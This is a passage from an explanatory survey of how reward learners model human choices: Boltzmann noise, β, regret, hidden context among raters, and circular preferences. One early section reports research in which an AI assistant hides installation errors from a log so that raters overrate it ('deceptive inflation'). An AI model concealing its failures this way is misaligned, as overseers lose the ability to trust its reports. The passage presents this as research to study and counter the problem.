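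Freedman and colleagues based another example on a plausible human bias, that people may consider only paths that end at the goal because the word "goal" suggests an end. The robot treated reaching the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. When the person demonstrated a long path through some lava, the robot inferred that they had rejected the safer path. The regret was 0.666. The entropy change of −0.614 means that the robot was also less certain about the person's values than it should have been.

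If someone chooses an option that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can tell immediately that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest making the list too long rather than too short, because this makes the disastrous B3 errors less likely. But the remaining errors are then harder to notice. If the list includes every option the person has and some they don't, as it does with the peanuts, none of their choices will show that it is wrong.

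### Choices made without the facts

Hausman's point that choices depend on beliefs also applies to value learners. Steinhardt and Evans give two examples. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to have wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. One observation can't show which explanation is right, but watching what the person does after learning the truth might.

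The same problem affects people who rate AI systems. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied raters who see only part of what an AI did. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages.

Suppose, to simplify the numbers, that half of all attempts succeed. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks the assistant is as likely to have hidden a failure as not to have tried.

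| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 6 | Success | 6 |
| Installation failed, error visible | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −3 |
| Assistant didn't try | 0 | Nothing | −3 |

An assistant that leaves errors visible has an average true reward of 1, and the rater estimates it correctly. One that hides them has a true reward of 0, but the rater estimates it at 1.5, so a reward model trained on these ratings will favor hiding errors. If the rater believed that a log showing no errors concealed a failure more than two-thirds of the time, hiding errors would no longer give the assistant an advantage.

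Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant looks better because raters overestimate it more. They also describe overjustification, where an assistant gives up real value so that raters won't underestimate it. For example, it might print a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that an installation worked. Suppose that what happened fully determines what raters see. Lang and colleagues proved that a policy that gets the highest possible ratings but isn't truly the best must then do at least one of these things, compared with a truly best policy that gets lower ratings.

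No one can detect the problem from the ratings alone, because in this setting an ordinary reward model can fit them perfectly by learning how good each outcome looks instead of how good it is. To find the problem, someone has to check what is missing from the log.

A learner could instead model what raters see and believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where the ordinary method failed, and it found the best policy in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings fitted several reward functions with different best policies. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. The learner can therefore infer only the average value of these two outcomes from the ratings, and a reward function that greatly overvalues switching off the messages can still fit. Unlike potential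 shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best even if the environment stays the same.

If no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. This result requires a model of what raters believe in every situation, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) simplifies this by describing a rater's belief as a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present. The ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs vary enough, across everything they might observe, to cover every combination of features that can occur.

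### Facts missing from the record

Sometimes people have information that the learner lacks. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that B is worth about 1.1 more than A for every patient, and that doctors choose the worse treatment a quarter of the time.

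The data fit this explanation and the true one equally well. Benac and colleagues therefore assume that the doctors chose almost optimally, and ask how much information would have to be missing for that to be true. Their method fits one reward function to the recorded data, then keeps that function fixed and adds the smallest adjustments to each patient's rewards that make the doctors' decisions look optimal. The total size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing.

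In tests, the measure rose, as it should, when the researchers deliberately hid more information. In simulated navigation tasks, it was 1.2 when the learner lacked one yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when it lacked two independent ones. In a cancer treatment simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's condition.

They also applied it to real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. With all 14 recorded clinical variables and the time, the ordinary method predicted 63% of treatments, and the adjustments had a size of 5.6. With only the time, it predicted 55%, and their size rose to 13.7. Adding variables that carried little information about treatment barely changed these results.

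The adjustments raised accuracy to about 90% in both cases, but this is weak evidence that the doctors knew something that wasn't in the records, because the method fits each patient's adjustments to that patient's own treatments. Mistakes by the doctors would also require adjustments, so the measure can't distinguish them from incomplete records, and it doesn't recover the missing facts. It is most useful as a warning, because a researcher who trusts the doctors but finds large adjustments shouldn't trust a reward function learned from these records.

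### When a wrong model predicts well

Even a complete record may not lead a learner to reject a wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small mistake about how the person plans could push its accuracy below 99%. A learner that only maximizes accuracy would then choose the model with the wrong values.

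Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable, but not reassuring, to argue that a model with the right goal should predict the details of behavior better. People who study for an exam do behave differently from people who read textbooks for fun. But linguists also expected language models with explicit grammatical structure to predict text better than models that only tracked sequences of words, and the grammatical models did no better.

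Steinhardt and Evans also simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and waits until the last day to do it. After six days, a learner that assumed her choices were optimal apart from random noise was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. When she finished it on the ninth day, the learner's estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed her behavior on all nine days to a high level of noise. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

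## What does treating mistakes as random noise add to the learned values?

At the end of Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, the learner explained Alice's nine days of behavior by assuming that she often chose at random. Most value learners have a noise term that can account for mistakes in this way. The term includes specific assumptions about which mistakes people make. Where those assumptions are false, the learner can interpret people's mistakes as evidence of what they value.

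### From Luce's axiom to the Boltzmann formula

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the Boltzmann formula to Luce's choice axiom, a rule from mathematical psychology. The axiom says that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If a diner picks cake three times as often as salad, they will still do so after soup joins the menu. It follows that each option has a fixed desirability v, and that

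P(option) = v(option) / sum of v over all the options.

Setting v to exp(β × value) gives the Boltzmann formula. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, retraces Luce's argument for why v has to be an exponential. The argument needs at least three options, and it assumes that the odds depend only on the difference in value and that people choose better options more often. The odds of cake over soup equal the odds of cake over salad times the odds of salad over soup, while the differences in value add up. Only an exponential turns these sums into products. If a difference of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, a difference of 2 has to give 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1. Luce wanted to describe people, but Pitis offers the axiom as a rule for designing artificial agents.

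Economists reached the same formula through random utility theory, which attributes the variation in people's choices to passing tastes rather than mistakes. Daniel McFadden's version treats these tastes as a random part of each option's value. These parts must be independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that maximum-entropy IRL and economists' models of repeated choice use the same rule, which reduces to McFadden's when people give no weight to the future. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly derives the Bradley–Terry model as the case where the quality of each answer follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape.

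*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions another justification for the Boltzmann rule, the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the choice rules that achieve a given average value, the Boltzmann rule spreads probability most evenly, so it builds in the least extra information. This gives an observer who knows nothing else a reason to start with that rule, but it isn't evidence about how people choose.

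### What the formula says about mistakes

Under the Boltzmann model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. With β = 1, a person picks the worse of two options 27% of the time if it is worse by 1, 12% if it is worse by 2, and 2% if it is worse by 4. The mistakes are also unsystematic. The better of two options is always more likely to be chosen, so the model cannot represent a temptation that people usually give in to.

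Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem as an example of a systematic mistake. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Suppose these people want the correct answer. The model predicts an even split at β = 0 and a mostly correct group at any higher β. A learner that uses this model must therefore infer that people want the wrong answer.

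### A second tray of cake

The axiom itself fails when some of the options are near copies of each other. Suppose a diner likes cake and salad equally and picks each half the time. The cafeteria then puts out a second tray of the same cake. The diner still picks salad half the time and now takes cake from each tray a quarter of the time. The Boltzmann model can explain this only if salad is better. With β = 1, a learner that counts the trays as separate options infers that salad is worth

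ln(0.50 / 0.25) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

more than cake, where ln is the natural logarithm. The estimate fits the choices perfectly. With ten trays, the gap would be 2.3. Even a diner who prefers cake by 0.5 would seem to prefer salad by 0.19 once there were two trays.

In random utility terms, the model wrongly assumes that the random parts of the options' utilities are independent. Whatever makes cake appealing today makes it appealing on both trays, but the model draws a separate random part for each tray, so cake gets two chances to have the highest utility. Pitis names similar actions as a case where designers shouldn't rely on the axiom.

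A researcher can merge two trays by hand. A robot's options are often paths through space, though, and these shade into one another with no clear point where one option ends and the next begins. Bobu and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of each path according to how many others resemble it:

P(path) ∝ exp(value of the path) / sum of its similarity to every available path, including itself.

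Similarity is highest for paths with the same features and falls toward zero as the features differ more. In the cafeteria, each tray of cake is fully similar to itself and to the other tray, which halves its weight. The model predicts that the diner takes salad half the time and cake from each tray a quarter of the time. A learner that uses this model infers that the two foods are equally good.

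Bobu and colleagues tested this model with 80 people, who chose routes around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw a route on the left and its mirror image on the right, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, similar to the one already there. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that only 23% of the second group would go left, while the similarity model still predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%. From the second group's choices, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer that the left route was worth about 0.7 more than a right-hand route with an average share of the choices, although the first group had slightly preferred the right.

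The second group had only 37 usable participants, and they favored one of the right-hand routes for reasons that neither model accounted for. Still, the result differed significantly from the Boltzmann model's prediction but not from the other model's.

The similarity model's advantage was less clear on a robot arm, where researchers can't list every possible path and have to compare each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. Twelve people showed the arm how to carry a mug without passing near a laptop. With samples of up to 100 paths, the Boltzmann learner's conclusions from a single demonstration varied more between samples than the similarity learner's. With 300 or more paths, the two were about equally stable. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann learner was more stable, though they couldn't tell whether it was also more accurate.

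To use the repair, someone also has to decide which options count as similar. Two trays of the same cake are duplicates if the person choosing cares only about the food, but not if they also care that one tray is next to a friend's table.

### What β does

β sets how much a learner trusts each choice. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, report that earlier work usually left it at 1 or fixed it at some other value for every type of feedback. With unlimited data of one type, Skalse and Abate's theorem makes a wrong β harmless, because it only rescales the rewards. Real learners often have little data, or several types of it.

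Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to a diner preferring cake by 1 and preferring salad by 1, and then sees the diner take salad once. The probability it assigns to the diner preferring salad rises to 55% with β = 0.2, 73% with β = 1, and 99% with β = 5. If the diner prefers cake and took the salad by mistake, the learner with β = 5 is almost certain of the wrong preference.

Ghosal and colleagues proved more generally that when a person makes a mistake, the probability that the model gives to that choice under the person's true values shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. If the person never makes mistakes, the true values remain among the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes. In their simulations, overestimating β also did more harm than underestimating it, so they advise researchers who can't measure β to guess low.

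Combining types of feedback can also distort how much the learner thinks one value matters relative to another. Suppose someone cares equally about keeping a cup level and keeping it away from a laptop, and each is worth 1 to them. They teach the robot about the first by comparing video clips, which they do reliably (β = 2), and about the second by steering the arm, which they do clumsily (β = 0.5). A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers that keeping the cup level is worth 2 and protecting the laptop is worth 0.5. Because the error no longer rescales everything equally, the robot will risk the laptop to keep the cup slightly more level.

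Ghosal and colleagues propose measuring β separately for each type of feedback. They told seven people what to aim for on a grid where slippery controls made demonstrating harder than comparing, then found the β that best fitted each type of feedback. The measured β gave better results than β = 1 for demonstrations and did no worse for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway.

The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request. In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative type if people were reliable, but comparisons were better if they were not. A demonstrator picks from every possible path, so an unreliable one often picks a path that reveals little. In a comparison, the robot can choose two clips that differ in a useful way. A robot that overestimates how well people demonstrate can therefore request demonstrations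 when comparisons would be more informative. The sample of seven people was very small. The method also requires telling people what to want before measuring how well they pursue it, which nobody can do outside an experiment.

A bias remains systematic even when β is fitted well. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who discounted the future too heavily, attended mainly to the most intense moments, or were too optimistic about what would happen. Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism, and a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann model matched their behavior almost perfectly, but many different reward functions fitted that behavior about equally well, and the learner still did worse than one that knew about the bias.

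Using the same β for everyone also affects comparisons between people. If one diner picks cake over salad 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time, a shared β implies that the second diner's preference for cake is twice as strong. If the learner fits β to each diner, it may find that they have the same tastes and the second is more careful. A machine that has to choose whose wishes to satisfy will act differently in the two cases. The same question arises with reward models that pool many raters.

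Horter and colleagues go further and vary β from one answer to the next. If three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer, a learner that uses β = 1 for every choice scores the biased answer 1.1 higher. If a language model flags the three choices as biased and the learner lowers β to 0.1 for each of them, the correct answer scores about 1.6 higher. The three choices then have less influence, but they still count as evidence for the biased answer.

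The method made trained models less likely to prefer biased answers, without making them worse at unrelated tasks. However, Horter and colleagues simulated the biased ratings, by default marking the biased answer as preferred in three of every four pairs. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a detector can find most of the biased answers, but not how often real raters prefer them. In this method, β now reflects someone's judgment about which choices were mistakes.

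### Do people judge the outcome or the decision?

The noise model says how the difference between two options turns into a choice, but a researcher also has to decide what that difference measures. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people who compare two clips add up the reward in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measured this by regret, which in a predictable environment is

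regret = best total possible from the start of the clip − (reward during the clip + best total possible from its end).

Two clips of a speeding car illustrate the difference. In one, the car drives toward a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash ends up with only a scrape. Suppose a scrape counts as a loss of 1 and a crash as a loss of 100.

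| | Car heads for the wall | Car escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best total possible from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best total possible from the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has much lower regret. If someone prefers the second clip, a learner that assumes people prefer higher summed reward would infer that scraping a wall is good.

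To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned the rules by playing, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Because they had set the rewards, they could calculate both the summed reward and the regret of every clip.

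Both models used the Boltzmann formula and differed only in the number they put into it. On held-out test answers, the average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typically giving people's actual answers probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret describes the answers better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects.

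With about 18 to 90 answers, reward functions learned with the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more answers, both always did. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without this batch that model did worse than driving at random.

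The regret model makes its own strong assumption, that people can recognize the best decision when they see it. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to work out, so participants probably couldn't always recognize it, but the model still did better.

### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they add up rewards, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of a reward function. The optimal advantage is how much worse each action is than the best one available, so the best action in every state scores 0 and the rest score below 0.

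In the cafeteria with cake on the left, turning left is worth 1.8 and turning right is worth 0.9. The advantage is therefore 0 for turning left and −0.9 for turning right. Eating either food scores 0, since the diner has nothing else to do at the counter. Treated as rewards, these numbers imply that the diner dislikes turning right and doesn't care about food. Knox and colleagues proved that using the exact advantage function as a reward function always leads to the same best actions as the true reward function. But like other shaped rewards, the advantage function can fail if the cafeteria swaps its counters.

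Errors in the learned advantage cause a further problem. When two clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the score of every step doesn't change which one people should prefer, so the comparisons can't determine that amount. The amount matters a great deal if the machine can choose when to finish. If some loop of actions earns a positive total, the machine can do best by repeating it forever, and if every loop loses points, it will end the task if it can. For example, if a robot gains a point for each step toward a goal when it should lose one, it will avoid reaching the goal.

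Researchers can reduce the error by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned function as a reward with taking the action it scored highest. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these, the better method could be predicted from the best available loop. They caution against taking these results as a reason to trust summed reward, because the arbitrary push toward or away from finishing appeared often.

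Their analysis also offers a new interpretation of how companies train chatbots. Raters compare single replies, and training treats each reply as if nothing came after it. This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because a clarifying question may be worth little until the user answers it. If raters judge decisions, the scores already include later benefits, and giving the highest-scoring reply at each turn is the right policy. The training procedure is the same either way. But the evidence that people judge by regret comes from a delivery game, so raters of text may judge differently.

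### How real behavior differs from the model

Researchers often test learning methods on artificial demonstrations. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) checked whether these are a good substitute for human ones. They studied adversarial imitation, in which one network is trained to distinguish the learner's behavior from the demonstrator's, while the learner is trained to make the two hard to distinguish. They trained more than 500,000 agents with different settings on ten tasks.

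The settings that worked best for artificial demonstrations were often not the best for human ones. For example, giving the first network the demonstrator's actions as well as the resulting situations usually helped with artificial demonstrations, but made results worse with human ones. The researchers point out that people pause to think. If someone waits nine steps before reaching for a door handle, 90% of their choices are to wait, and a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that waiting is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than reaching.

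This comparison isn't a direct test of the Boltzmann model, because trained agents produced the artificial demonstrations. Only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, had human data. The people could also stop when they thought they had finished, while the learner always had to continue for 200 steps.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that feedback depends on who gives it and in what setting, and changes over time. An expert can judge things that a novice can't, and a tired rater may become less careful. They present no new data, but they note that one benchmark built to simulate irrational raters wasn't based on human data or on research into cognitive biases.

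*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports a more direct test. Its model applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single actions, so a person with a bad habit keeps it from one step to the next. A machine can then learn someone's habits by watching them briefly. When the reward was known, this model predicted human behavior better than the ordinary Boltzmann model. The paper leaves open whether the new model also recovers unknown rewards better.

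For ratings of text, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the fixed Gumbel shape with a distribution the model learns for each answer. The method was 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models on standard tests. It also changes how the network produces its scores, so dropping the Gumbel assumption may account for only part of the gain.

### Why researchers keep using it

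The Boltzmann model is attractive mainly because it makes learning manageable, as Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge. Richer models can require much more computation. To calculate regret, for instance, a learner must find the best possible behavior under every reward function it considers, although Knox and colleagues found a faster approximation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) says that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler and much research already builds on it. The paper's approach is to train people to judge clips in the way the model assumes.

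A simple model can also be good enough. In the delivery game, a few hundred answers led to near-optimal driving even though summed reward described people's judgments less well. Ghosal and colleagues found that adjusting β helped with some biases that the model doesn't represent. But these were small grids where the researchers knew the true rewards and could see when the learner had gone wrong. Someone who uses the same model to learn unknown values can't make that check, and a good fit to people's choices doesn't show that the learned values are right.

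## What do reward models assume about the people who rate answers?

In the delivery game, the researchers set the rewards, so every participant judged by the same rules. People who rate a chatbot's answers bring their own values, and companies usually pool the ratings to train one reward model. Pooling them this way assumes, in addition to the Bradley–Terry formula, that one number can represent how good an answer is, that all raters share one scale, and that they disagree only because of random noise.

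*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that such assumptions hold to varying degrees, because some ratings reflect stable preferences, others reflect weak preferences that partly depend on how the question is asked, and some reflect no preference at all. Researchers don't yet have tools to tell these kinds of ratings apart.

Pooled ratings don't show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They would agree that often if they all wanted the same answer in each pair but picked the wrong one 16% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes but 16% of them wanted the opposite of what the rest wanted. In both cases, a standard reward model treats the raters as people with the same tastes who sometimes make mistakes.

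### Pooling raters who disagree

Suppose a chatbot can give answer A, B or C. From best to worst, 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Raters make no mistakes and see each pair equally often.

| Pair | Actual share | Share predicted by the best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both of the other answers, but the reward model gives B the highest score, about 0.3 above A, because the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's total wins. Adding up each answer's share of wins against the other two gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 for B, and 0.4 for C.

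In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a rating but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, "hidden context". They proved that with unlimited data, and with every pair of answers compared equally often, a reward model trained on ratings affected by hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival the voter ranks lower.

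The result also depends on which pairs raters see. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the real choices on average, giving more weight to pairs that raters compare more often. In the example, A scores highest if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. A also scores highest if the company stops showing C, which nobody ranks first.

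B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. It depends on how strongly raters prefer one to the other. If each rater's favorite of the two is worth 1 more to them than the other, A is better by 0.2 on average. If the difference is 2 for the 40% who prefer B and still 1 for everyone else, B is better by 0.2. The rankings are the same in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context.

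Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point by reading about it and the other 20% gain 10. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that strong preferences should always count for more, because catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

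Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A falsely rank B last, B's total falls from 1.4 to 0.8, and A wins.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, and a model trained on both kinds of ratings did so for 25.1%. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so for just 3.7%, but it picked out the more helpful answer no better than chance.

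The researchers then trained a model on both kinds of rating that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wider where the raters' criteria conflict. When they ranked answers by the low end of this range, the harmful answer ranked higher for 13.4% of the prompts, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. They didn't have to tell the model which instructions each rater had received. But using the low end is a decision about values, because it gives priority to the more critical standard.

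### Why pairs can't reveal the types of rater

If each rater compares only one pair of answers, it can be impossible for a company to find the groups in its data and train a model for each, however many raters there are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) proved this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. In their proof, half the raters have exactly the opposite values to the other half. One half chooses an answer with the same probability that the other half chooses its rival, so every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all the raters chose at random.

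Asking raters to choose among three answers can distinguish raters who disagree from raters who choose at random. Suppose half of the raters like long answers, half like short ones, and all of them see a short, a medium and a long answer. If each step up in length adds 2 points to an answer's value for those who like long answers and subtracts 2 for the others, then 44% of raters choose the short answer, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. Raters choosing at random would pick each answer a third of the time.

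Chidambaram and colleagues use a general result from economics, which Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. If there are unlimited raters and each chooses once among three or more options, their choices are enough to identify the whole distribution of values. The result requires that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the options vary enough, and that the options people see don't depend on their values. Having each rater compare many pairs would also work, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, which could be very large for a language model.

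The researchers tested this with simulated raters who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. They used a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that sorted raters into groups as it learned. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still assumes the Bradley–Terry formula. For the two opposite personalities, the method predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices correctly when it learned from pairs, and 58.4% for both when it learned from choices among three. Models trained with the true groups and plenty of data reached 76.0% and 77.3%. The third option helped, but a proof about unlimited data doesn't mean that a real dataset will be large enough.

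Information about the raters would also help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single chatbot for a mixed population should maximize the average reward across types of people. It proves that nobody can learn how answers rank by this average from pairwise comparisons without information about the raters. Even a little of this information improves the result, and full feedback from every type of person is enough to learn the best policy.

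### Asking twice, and allowing "no preference"

Even for a single pair of answers, a 50–50 split can mean several things. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out which extra questions would distinguish these meanings.

| What causes the split | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Raters who choose "no preference" if they can |
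|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

They measure lasting disagreement as

2 × (how often two raters disagree − how often one rater disagrees with themselves).

This measure is 1 for the firmly divided raters and 0 for the others. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors disagreed with each other 27.4% of the time. Their value would be 0 if they also changed their own answers 27.4% of the time, and about 0.55 if they never did.

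Each cause calls for a different response. A company can average out noise, but it might give users different answers when they are firmly divided, and ask for more detail when they have no preference. In simulations, a program given only ordinary comparisons chose among these responses little better than chance. It chose reliably only when the data included both repeated questions and a "no preference" option.

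The method assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Raters who stay consistent with an arbitrary first choice, as Ariely and colleagues' students did, would appear to have firm preferences. Raters may often be forced to make arbitrary choices, since *Beyond the Binary* (2024) found many pairs in existing datasets where one answer just paraphrased the other.

Repeated questions can also show how much people care. Suppose 70% of users value model A's answers 1 point more than model B's, and 30% value B's 3 points more. B is better by 0.2 points on average. With β = 1, the larger group picks A 73% of the time and the smaller group picks B 95% of the time, so A wins about 53% of all comparisons. The smaller group's preference is three times as strong, but they can't pick B three times as often as the larger group picks A. *The Sign Estimator* describes the general problem,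 which is that the standard method can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, studied how many times each user must compare the same two models on the same task. They build on a result in Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's *Distortion of AI Alignment* that one comparison per user isn't enough, even with unlimited users. An obvious method is to estimate each user's preference separately and average the estimates. If it limits these estimates to the possible range, the estimate for a user at the top of the range can be too low but never too high, and adding users doesn't remove this bias. When the gap between two models' average values halves, this method needs about four times as many repeats per user.

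Aiyer and Shao found better methods, for which halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats, and proved that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. One of them replaces the log-odds for each user with

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/wins) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/losses),

divided by β. For a user who picks A three times out of four, the estimate is 1.83 − 1 = 0.83 if β is 1. Any single estimate is rough, but the bias in the average shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats.

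Existing data rarely include such repeats. A January 2024 dataset from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The methods also assume that β is known and equal for everyone, so their estimates can make careful raters appear to have strong feelings.

### Preferences that run in circles

A reward model that gives each answer a single score also can't represent circular preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Each answer wins equally often overall, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair.

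One person can have circular preferences too. Suppose a rater prefers the more accurate of two answers, or the shorter one if they are almost equally accurate. If A is slightly shorter and slightly less accurate than B, and B is slightly shorter and slightly less accurate than C, the rater picks A over B and B over C. But the small differences in accuracy add up, so the rater may pick C over A.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models' own choices can form circles in the same way as those of the three groups of raters. A model may follow one consistent ranking in some samples and a different one in others, so its choices look incoherent only when researchers pool them.

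A reward model that scores answers on several qualities and then adds up the scores still can't represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes this point about several newer reward models. Models that take two answers at once can represent circular preferences, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers require 45 comparisons instead of 10 scores.

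The General Preference Model, which *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on, avoids most of this problem by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and its advantage over another answer is the sine of the angle between them. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.87. Using 0.87 as the difference in scores in the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 70% chance of winning, close to the two-thirds in the example.

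If preferences are circular, no answer is best, so a chatbot needs a different goal. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes Nash learning, which looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. For the three equal groups, this policy gives each answer a third of the time.

Dropping the single score can also change whose preferences prevail. Among the raters who split 60–40, A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, so Nash learning always gives A, even though 40% of them like it least. The ordinary reward model favors B. The Nash policy wins more head-to-head comparisons, but this doesn't make it fairer or better for people on average.

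### When disagreement counts as unreliability

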